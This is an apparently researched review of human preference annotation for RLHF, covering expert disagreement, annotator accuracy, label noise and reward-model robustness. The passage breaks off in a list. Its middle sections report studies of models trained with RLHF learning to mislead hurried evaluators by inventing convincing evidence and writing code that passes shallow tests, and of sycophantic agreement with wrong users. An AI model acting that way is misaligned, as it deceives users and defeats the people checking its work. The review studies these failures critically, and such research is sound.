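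A rubric helps experts agree when it specifies what a response must do. The psychiatrists shared a rubric, but it left room for two incompatible ideas of adequate boundaries, whereas the financial rubrics listed specific requirements for each question. Even yes-or-no criteria don't guarantee agreement. In HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with AI, physicians marked whether a response met criteria such as seeking missing context. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found disagreement on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two of them answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36.

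Unlike the three psychiatrists, these physicians differed little in overall strictness. Physician identity explained 2.4% of the variance in labels and the criterion explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. The physicians could still have different outlooks, because one who is strict about emergency referrals and relaxed about hedging might be average overall. Most of the unexplained variance could come from such case-by-case differences or from inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't separate the two, because no physician judged the same case twice.

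### Learning one expert's judgement

A developer could avoid the disagreement by copying a single expert. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine experts from language research and the IT industry, who had scored business proposals generated from patents. The researchers tried to make a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, predict each expert's exact scores on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness.

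Some experts were much easier for the model to imitate than others. With no examples, it matched an expert's score between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. After fine-tuning on each expert's own scores, the range was 22% to 46%.

Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria and explain some example scores. They supplied this information through model editing, which makes small targeted changes to a model's parameters. For seven of the nine experts, adding the written criteria made predictions worse than using only the expert's professional background. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' judgement is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have described reasons they hadn't used. Model editing may also have been a poor fit, since researchers designed it mainly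 to correct facts. The result is better evidence that stated criteria are hard to use than that experts can't state their real criteria.

Prediction accuracy varied widely by quality, averaging 36% for technical validity and 34% for market size, but 6% for whether a real need existed and 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to some qualities being easier to judge from the proposal's text alone. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, because they elsewhere list it among the qualities that need outside knowledge.

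About three months later, experts scored some of the proposals again. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point, and 25% fell by one point. All three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores. This result is a reason to test whether experts' scores stay consistent over time, but it is too weak to show how quickly their judgement drifts.

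### Error or legitimate difference

One view is that experts disagree largely because developers set the task badly. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, recommends checking draft guidelines against a list of common gaps before any expert sees them, and then having the experts calibrate. The report's reasons are that expert time is expensive and that different readings of the same instruction are often avoidable.

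The HealthBench analysis gives this view some support. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked information or was unclearly worded, 13.4% of cases with genuine medical uncertainty, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. A separate group of physicians had assigned the prompts to these categories. Doctors can agree that a good answer should admit medical uncertainty, but they fill in missing details differently. However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even with better prompts.

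Others argue that disagreement often reflects several acceptable answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians, who were not experts, whether responses to local questions were acceptable. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards this "hidden consensus".

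The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each one at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two majority-approved responses. The written reasons are better evidence, because some participants defended a rejected response on coherent local or practical grounds. A reward model can also give two acceptable answers similar scores instead of discarding the runner-up, although strong optimisation may then magnify the small gap.

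A few labels per item can't show whether raters have different standards or one of them misread the item. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines labels for hateful and offensive posts, points out that a two-to-one split may reflect either. Many judgements from the same people are more informative. Rater C's standard on boundaries was visible because C applied it to 360 responses. If C had labelled only five, it would have looked like noise.

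### What averaging assumes

Whether to average experts depends on why a developer asked them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles. Annotators may extend the designer's own judgement to cases the designer has no time to consider. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. Each role calls for different treatment of disagreement:

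| Role | Who should label | What disagreement suggests | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designer's judgement | People who predict the designer's choices well | Someone has misjudged what the designer wants | Majority vote, which the designer may overrule |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Someone is mistaken | Majority vote, if most annotators are usually right and their errors are independent |
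| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The community is divided | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | People want different things | A fair procedure, often starting from majority rule |

Requiring high agreement is a sensible quality check for the first two rows, but for the last two it can remove the views that the developer set out to collect, because it excludes annotators who disagree.

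Coyne places InstructGPT in the first row because Ouyang and colleagues largely aimed to match their own preferences and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's early work is closer to the second row because it mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne suspects that many annotators can't tell which role they have, and that this partly explains low agreement. For example, an instruction to choose the more harmless answer doesn't specify whether to follow company policy, personal judgement or public opinion.

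Coyne recommends separate labelling processes for different qualities instead of one overall preference. Whether a medication dose is correct is a question of fact, so a developer should ask people with the relevant knowledge, and can reasonably combine their answers. The tone of a chatbot is mostly the designer's choice. Coyne favours giving a representative group authority over politically contested questions. Even with separate processes, someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts, as the financial experts did when they compared whole answers.

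The psychiatrists' ratings involve more than one kind of question. Whether a reply makes a suicidal person more likely to seek help is a factual question, so averaging several informed guesses is reasonable, even if nobody in the experiment could observe the answer. Whether an AI must always say it isn't a professional is partly a choice about how it should behave. Three psychiatrists can advise on the consequences, but on Coyne's account they have no authority to make that choice for everyone, because they aren't a representative sample of the public.

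Jafari and colleagues object that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that matches no expert's view. For boundaries, averaging wouldn't even produce a compromise, because Rater C's scores barely vary. Including them lowers nearly every response's average by the same amount, so the other two psychiatrists determine the ranking almost entirely. Since a reward model learns only from differences between scores, C's demand for an explicit reminder would have almost no effect on it.

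## How often annotators prefer the better answer

The psychiatrists judged replies to invented messages, so nobody could find out which reply would have helped. When answers can be checked independently, as with a program that has tests or a factual claim, researchers can measure how often people are right. Recent results range from barely better than guessing to an estimated 95%, and much depends on what the annotators know and how much time they have.

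### Facts, code and proofs

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), 475 crowdworkers fact-checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They could search the web and took two to three minutes per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over five or six ratings was right 80.6%. If every sentence were equally hard and the raters' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of five raters with 75% accuracy would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that many raters got the same sentences wrong.

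An AI fact-checker with a search engine scored 87.7% on the same sentences. Individual human raters improved with practice, reaching 82.7% in a later round. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, seeing the AI's search results and quotations from sources raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. But when raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

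People do much worse when they lack the background to judge an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time. They then questioned a language model, knowing it was usually but not always right, and spent about seven minutes on each question overall. Their accuracy rose to 71%, but the model alone was right on 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

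Programmers also miss errors in code that they are qualified to read. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, judge assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a function's result is right. Participants recognised 73.9% of correct assertions but only 49.0% of incorrect ones, spending about two minutes on each. Their reported confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

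Kaufman and Murali showed programmers one assertion at a time, whereas a preference label compares two outputs. If the same programmers had to choose between a correct and an incorrect assertion by judging each separately, and guessed when both looked right or both looked wrong, they would choose the correct one about 61% of the time. Seeing the two side by side might help, because the difference between them could reveal the mistake.

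Developers may check even less carefully in everyday work. Of the 116 surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Nearly all (99.1%) had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This shows that the problem is familiar outside the laboratory, but not how often it occurs, since a single bug was enough for a developer to be counted.

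Annotators are most accurate when they are specialists who can take their time. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They had official solutions where these existed, and they could decline to mark a proof that was too convoluted. Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this that each judge errs 5% of the time.

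Experts help less when they judge work outside their own area. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which covers research-level mathematics, two graders gave a solution the same mark from 0 to 3 in only 56.2% of comparisons. In some cases, the second grader had marked a good solution as wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed. The programmers' usual error was the opposite, accepting wrong answers.

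Answer keys contain mistakes too. Jain and colleagues took their correct answers from more careful human raters, so the 75.1% partly measures agreement with those raters. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, and found 15 incorrect or inconsistent. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), newer benchmarks often copy faulty answer keys and preference labels from older ones. A difference of two or three points between groups of annotators may therefore mean little. But faulty keys are unlikely to explain why programmers accepted half of the incorrect assertions, because three researchers had reviewed each assertion.

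### Rewarding what looks good

An annotator sees only part of what matters about an output, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the output as if that belief were true. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the judges thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback.

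The same thing can happen with code. Suppose annotators value a working program at 5 points and easy reading at 1 point, and subtract 10 points for a security hole. Program A has a hole that is hard to spot:

| Program | Works | Easy to read | Security hole | True value | Value the annotator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes, hidden | −4 | 6 |
| B | Yes | No | No | 5 | 5 |

Annotators who miss the hole judge A to be one point better than B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of them choose A, although it is nine points worse by their own values. Those who notice the hole almost always choose B, but most annotators still choose A unless at least about a third notice it. The labels are wrong even though the annotators reported their preferences carefully and understood the instructions.

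Lang and Forré ask when the annotator's real objective can be recovered from such feedback. They describe each output $y$ by a list of true features, $\lambda(y)$, and a list of the features that the annotator believes it has, $\epsilon(y)$. If $R$ lists how much the annotator values each feature, then

$$\text{true value} = \lambda(y)\cdot R, \qquad \text{feedback} = \epsilon(y)\cdot R.$$

The features are, in order, "works", "easy to read" and "security hole". Program A has true features $(1,1,1)$ but believed features $(1,1,0)$, while program B has $(1,0,0)$ for both. The feedback scores of 6 for A and 5 for B show that a working program is worth 5 and easy reading is worth 1. They give no information about security holes, because someone who liked holes would have given the same scores.

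According to their theorem, this ambiguity disappears and the true objective can be recovered if the true features of every possible output are a linear combination of the believed features of outputs that the annotator has judged. This condition is also necessary if nothing is known in advance about what the annotator might value.

Suppose the annotator also judges program C, which works, is hard to read and has an obvious security hole. Its true and believed features are both $(1,0,1)$, and its score is −5. Now

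$$\lambda(A) = (1,1,1) = \epsilon(A) + \epsilon(C) - \epsilon(B),$$

so the true value of A is $6 - 5 - 5 = -4$. The annotator never noticed the hole in A, but the score for C showed how much they dislike holes.

This correction depends on knowing that A has a hole and that the annotator believed it didn't. An ordinary reward model doesn't have this information, so it learns that people like programs such as A. Lang and Forré show that a broader account of the annotator's beliefs can replace an exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building the broader account from the internal features of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

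### Training against hurried evaluators

If annotators reward what looks good, training on their judgements may teach a policy to make wrong answers look better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite work from 2022 and 2023 in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or long. They asked whether RLHF would make such errors harder to catch when nobody was trying to train a deceptive model.

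Wen and colleagues' reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. The evaluators could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens it was far too long for most people to read in that time. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

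In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem from APPS, a collection of coding challenges. They could run the program and write their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had produced them.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments on the same kind of task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, there weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

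| Training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong. It rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. The model's correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Evaluators did worse than random guessing when they judged answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model.

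The evaluators were as diligent as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the outputs had changed. The original reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model's code was harder to read, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

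### What the re-examination found

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) after finding serious problems in its code. During training, the program cut each story off after about 480 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the questions, and for 86–88% of them it wasn't. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so sounding plausible was almost the only way to earn a higher reward.

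When the critics re-ran the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of falling slightly. In another run, they kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning step but withheld the story. The policy learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The missing stories therefore explain most of the failure to learn, while the small fall in accuracy also depended on the older setup.

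Wen says the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics answer that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. Their objection is convincing for the reading task, because a developer who wanted correct answers about a story would not normally hide the story from both the policy and the reward model.

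However, the critics re-ran only the automatic measurements for one of the three settings. They didn't repeat the human study, retrain with the task-specific reward model, or retrain the programming model. The task-specific reward model also lacked the story, so its results are open to the same objection. For programming, the critics found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. These problems are a reason to doubt the size of the effect, but nobody has shown that the effect would disappear without them.

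The evaluators' mistakes are still valid measurements of how people judge these outputs. Even before RLHF, evaluators approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs. The reading results also show that arguments optimised to satisfy a reward model that can't check them will fool hurried people, even though those people could check them against the passage. But these results are poor evidence of how often a well-built training process would produce such arguments. ICLR Blogposts accepts the general claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and notes that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

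### Agreeable wrong answers

A wrong answer may also win because it agrees with the user. Researchers call this sycophancy, and several have traced it to annotators who prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for that preference in three public datasets. They used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

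| Comparisons | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is modest and partly justified, since a response that accepts a true statement is usually better than one that disputes it. The last row matters more because *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that mild optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs if, on prompts where the user is wrong, agreeing responses earn more reward on average than correcting ones. An average over all prompts can hide this difference. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement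 was strongest where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, while in Community Alignment it was slightly reversed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the difference comes partly from how each dataset was collected. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own messages. Anthropic's crowdworkers played the part of a user, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The comparison can't show that agreement caused the preference, because the two responses also differed in other ways. An agreeable response may have won because it was clearer, for example. Still, one of the three datasets shows almost no sign that annotators reward flattery, so the tendency doesn't seem to be universal.

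### Why agreement between annotators doesn't help

Annotators who share a mistake can agree perfectly, as with the leap-year question. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes such mistakes, which the item causes, from lasting differences between annotators and momentary slips. Comparing annotators can reveal the differences, and showing annotators the same item again can reveal the slips, but neither check catches a shared mistake.

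The Open Proof Corpus's 5% error rate comes from the same calculation that gave 16% for InstructGPT's annotators. The calculation uses only how often judges agree, so it has a second solution, here 95%, because judges who were wrong that often would agree at the same rate. We reject that solution only because we know from other evidence that the judges are good at mathematics.

Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and some errors are presumably subtle enough for both judges to overlook. Suppose both judges overlooked an error on 5% of proofs and made independent mistakes at the estimated rate on the rest. They would agree on 90.9% of proofs instead of 90.4%, but their true error rate would be almost 10%, about twice the estimate.

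Agreement can rise as answers become more misleading. One incorrect assertion in Kaufman and Murali's experiment fooled 90% of the programmers who saw it. The assertion was meant to check a function that returns the items two lists share, without repeats, but it rejected some correct results when the first list contained duplicates. Two of those programmers chosen at random would agree about the assertion 82% of the time, more often than InstructGPT's annotators agreed. Asking more programmers to read the assertion would only have confirmed the mistake, but running it on the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] exposes the error.

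## What wrong labels do to the reward model

A reward model trained on those programmers' judgements learns only from the labels and cannot run the assertion to check them. The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes mostly lower the model's confidence in preferences it still predicts correctly, but it learns patterned mistakes as part of what makes a response good.

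### Random flips

Suppose a fraction $P$ of annotators would choose A over B if nobody ever slipped, and each label flips with probability $e$, whatever the pair. A label then favours A in two cases: the annotator prefers A and the label survives, or the annotator prefers B and the label flips. The observed preference for A is

$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P.$$

InstructGPT's 73% agreement implied an error rate of about 16%, on the optimistic reading. At that rate, a true preference of 90% appears as 77%, and 77% is what the reward model learns:

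| True preference for A | True score gap | Observed preference | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.27 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 66% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 77% | 1.22 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 83% | 1.61 |

A keeps its lead in every row below the first because $1-2e$ is positive whenever $e$, the fraction of labels flipped, is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the order reverses. Even below one half, the gaps shrink, and wide gaps shrink most. With 16% of labels flipped, no observed preference can exceed 84%, so no learned gap can exceed 1.66.

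This uneven shrinkage can reverse the order of two outputs that annotators never compared directly. Suppose annotators compare X with C, Y with B, and B with C. The true gaps are 4.4 for X over C, 2.0 for Y over B, and 2.0 for B over C, so X is better than Y by 0.4. The learned gaps are about 1.6 for X over C and 1.15 for each of the other two pairs. This puts Y about 2.3 above C, and therefore ahead of X.

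A developer who knows $e$ can build it into the formula and recover the true gaps. Christiano and colleagues did this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which gives an $e$ of 5% because half of random answers are right by chance.

Random error also increases the number of labels needed to tell a mild preference from a coin flip. Flipping a fraction $e$ of labels at random moves the measured preference closer to 50%, so detecting it takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. That is 2.2 times as many when 16% of labels are flipped, 6 times at 30%, and 25 times at 40%.

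### Errors with a pattern

Real labeling mistakes are rarely spread evenly over a dataset. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give each item its own probability of a wrong label. They show that ordinary training then pulls the model towards the right and the wrong label in proportion to how often each occurs. Suppose 80% of pairs are easy, with 5% of labels wrong, and 20% are hard, with 60% wrong. The overall error rate is again 16%, but the reward model learns the wrong order on the hard pairs, and more labels make this outcome more certain.

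There is some evidence that people's errors do concentrate on the hard items. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority choice became the label. For comparison, they trained other policies on labels computed from each task's true reward function. After the first round of feedback, when the figure was still moving almost at random, the human labels produced better policies than the computed ones on all three tasks.

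After the last round of feedback, the policies trained on human labels did worse than those trained on computed labels. Relative to a policy trained directly on the true reward, they earned 61% of the return for standing, 80% for walking and 53% for running, compared with 96%, 91% and 60% for the policies trained on computed labels. People seem to have struggled once both clips showed nearly the right behaviour. With 50 votes per pair, careless mistakes should mostly have cancelled out, so the shortfall probably came from differences that most people couldn't see or didn't care about.

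Errors tied to a feature of the output are harder still to remove. Suppose annotators respond to quality, $q$, but also like length, $\ell$, for its own sake:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((q_A - q_B) + b(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big).$$

This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with $q + b\ell$ as the score, so a reward model can fit the labels perfectly by treating length as a kind of quality. If $b$ is 0.5 per hundred words, an answer that is 400 words longer gets a bonus of 2 points. Annotators would choose it over an equally good short answer 88% of the time, and 73% of the time even if it were one point worse. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of $b$ more precise. Correcting for random flips wouldn't help either, because no label has flipped.

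### How much random error reward models tolerate

An influential early test suggested that reward models can tolerate many random labelling errors. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets, then repeated the training after flipping some of the labels. With 30% flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. Shen and colleagues called the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

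These percentages make the models look better than they are, because random guessing is already 50% accurate. If a model's best accuracy was 65%, guessing would retain 77% of it. The lowest result, 79% for a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, may therefore be close to chance. The results around 95% do show that those models tolerate wrong labels.

The flip formula explains much of that tolerance. Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, and random flips don't change that order. As the formula predicts, Shen and colleagues found that the models' predicted preferences moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written labels, the flips even reduced the average gap between the models' confidence and how often they were right, from 0.183 to 0.086.

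The datasets also had more labels than training needed. Flipping 30% of labels loses about as much information as discarding five-sixths of them, or halving the dataset between two and three times. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, benefited most from size, yet doubling it raised accuracy by only 2.4–4.7% on average. Halving it two or three times should then lower accuracy by around 6–12%, roughly as much as the flipped labels did.

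A similar level of random error did far more damage in a robotics experiment. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, simulated four annotators who each labelled their own pairs of robot movements. Three followed the true reward with some randomness, and the fourth did the same but reversed every preference. If the pairs are assigned to annotators at random, this is equivalent to flipping 25% of labels at random for an algorithm that ignores who gave each label. PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm of this kind, almost never succeeded at sweeping a puck into a hole with a robot arm. When the fourth annotator instead answered at random, which amounts to flipping 12.5% of labels, every method learned something.

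Two differences probably explain why 25% wrong labels were ruinous here when Shen and colleagues found 30% tolerable. The robot rarely succeeds at first, so few labels carry much information about success. PEBBLE also alternates between training the policy and collecting labels on its latest behaviour, so a poor reward model leads to poor behaviour, which then supplies the next pairs to label. This loop is absent from tests on a fixed dataset.

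### How many labels are wrong

Pan and colleagues estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Items | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | 355,456 | 47.8% |

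They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors, but give few details of how they applied it. Its standard method trains a classifier on part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest, repeating this with different parts until every item has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The tool then sets a threshold for each label, equal to the average predicted probability of that label among the items that carry it. It flags an item when the predicted probability of a different label exceeds that label's threshold.

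A flagged label is surprising, but not necessarily wrong. Pan and colleagues scored single responses, whereas Anthropic's data contains only choices between two. The 321,600 items are about twice the number of comparisons, so each chosen response probably became a "good" item and each rejected one a "bad" item. If an annotator picked the better of two decent lentil soup recipes, the other would count as bad. The classifier would predict that it is good, and the tool would flag it even though the annotator made no mistake.

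The two highest figures may mostly reflect such cases. This method would flag about half of all items if nothing about a single response predicted whether it had won, and the figure for the Reddit data is close to that. Shen and colleagues also found that the paired responses in Anthropic's data are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, so many of the comparisons in Anthropic's data are probably close.

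Agreement rates give another reason to doubt the 39% figure. If annotators each mislabeled 39% of pairs independently, they would agree only 52% of the time, but the published agreement for Anthropic's data is 63%. On the same assumptions, 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25%, which is still high.

The low figures could be too low, because a classifier can learn a consistent labelling mistake and then won't flag it. GPT-4 wrote the UltraFeedback labels, and if it nearly always favoured long answers, the tool would flag the few labels that favoured shorter ones. The estimates are best read as a measure of how predictable each dataset's labels are, and can't be used to rank the datasets by accuracy.

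### When people judge decisions instead of rewards

A carefully chosen label can also mislead the reward model if the annotator means something different by a preference than the algorithm assumes. This matters most when annotators compare sequences of actions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied the problem with a simple delivery game. A vehicle loses a point for every move and gains a point for every coin it collects and 50 points for reaching its destination.

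Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the destination, and an annotator sees two paths of three moves each. Path A heads away from the destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1. Path B heads straight for the destination, for a total of −3. Most algorithms assume that annotators compare these totals, in which case annotators would choose A 88% of the time.

However, path B leaves the vehicle three moves from the destination, where it can still gain 47 points and finish with 44. Path A leaves it nine moves away, where it can finish with 40 at best. Regret is the best possible total minus the best total still available after the path. It is 4 for A and 0 for B, so someone who compares regret would choose B 98% of the time. An algorithm designed on the assumption that people compare sums would infer from this choice that coins are bad.

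When chance is involved, people may judge a path in a third way, by how much it improved the vehicle's prospects, including through luck. In a lottery example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, someone who judges results prefers a winning ticket to a losing one, while someone who judges decisions thinks buying either was a mistake.

The distinction mostly disappears for a chatbot that people judge on one complete answer at a time. It matters more for AI agents that take many steps and for training that scores partial reasoning. Kim and colleagues designed their regret-based method for such cases, but its gains are weak evidence about human judgement because the preference labels in their experiments came from AI models for general chat and from answer checking for mathematics, rather than from people.

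Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how annotators choose, rather than change the algorithm. They taught every annotator the game's scoring, so the researchers knew the true reward function and could test which rule people followed. They then displayed each path's sum of rewards or its regret, taught people to calculate one of these, or only reworded the question. The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage comparing sums, or with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage comparing regret.

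| Intervention | Rule encouraged | Did choices follow the rule more closely? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Sum of rewards | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule | Sum of rewards | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Teach the rule | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | Sum of rewards | Yes | Yes |
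| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Sum of rewards | Yes | Yes |
| Reword the question | Regret | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Reword the question, in a game with chance | Improved prospects | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Reword the question, in a game with chance | Regret | Unclear | Mixed |

The first intervention is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could display the true reward would not need to learn it. The others could be used in practice, but only nine or ten people took part in each condition, and the researchers judged the last column by eye from performance curves. Training can clearly change how people choose, at least in the game they trained on. The evidence that rewording the question has much effect is weaker, although rewording is easy to try.

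Getting annotators to follow the assumed rule didn't always improve the learned reward function. People who learned to compare paths by their summed reward did so, yet the reward functions learned from their choices got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is because very different reward functions can explain the same comparisons of sums. For example, adding a point to every move changes no comparison between paths of equal length, but it can make driving in circles earn more reward than finishing.

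In the new game, people with no training in either rule followed the regret rule more closely than trained people followed the sum rule. This suggests it would often be easier to change the algorithm's assumption than the annotators' habits. The sum rule remains popular because it makes learning much simpler. The regret rule requires an estimate of the best possible future, which changes whenever the learned reward does.

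### Learning which annotators to trust

A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can try to estimate everyone's reliability while training the reward model. TriTrust, the method that Hosseini and colleagues propose, gives annotator $k$ a single trust value $\alpha_k$ and changes the Bradley-Terry formula to

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k(r_A - r_B)\big).$$

If A scores 2 points more than B, an annotator with a trust of 1 should choose A 88% of the time. At a trust of 0 the choice is a coin flip, and at −1 the annotator should choose A only 12% of the time. The name refers to these three cases: the method trusts the first annotator, ignores the second and flips the labels of the third. Nobody else needs to label the same pairs. Training goes as follows:

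1. Every output starts with a score of zero, and every annotator starts with the same positive trust.
2. The first update is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to all the labels, so the scores move in the direction that most annotators favour.
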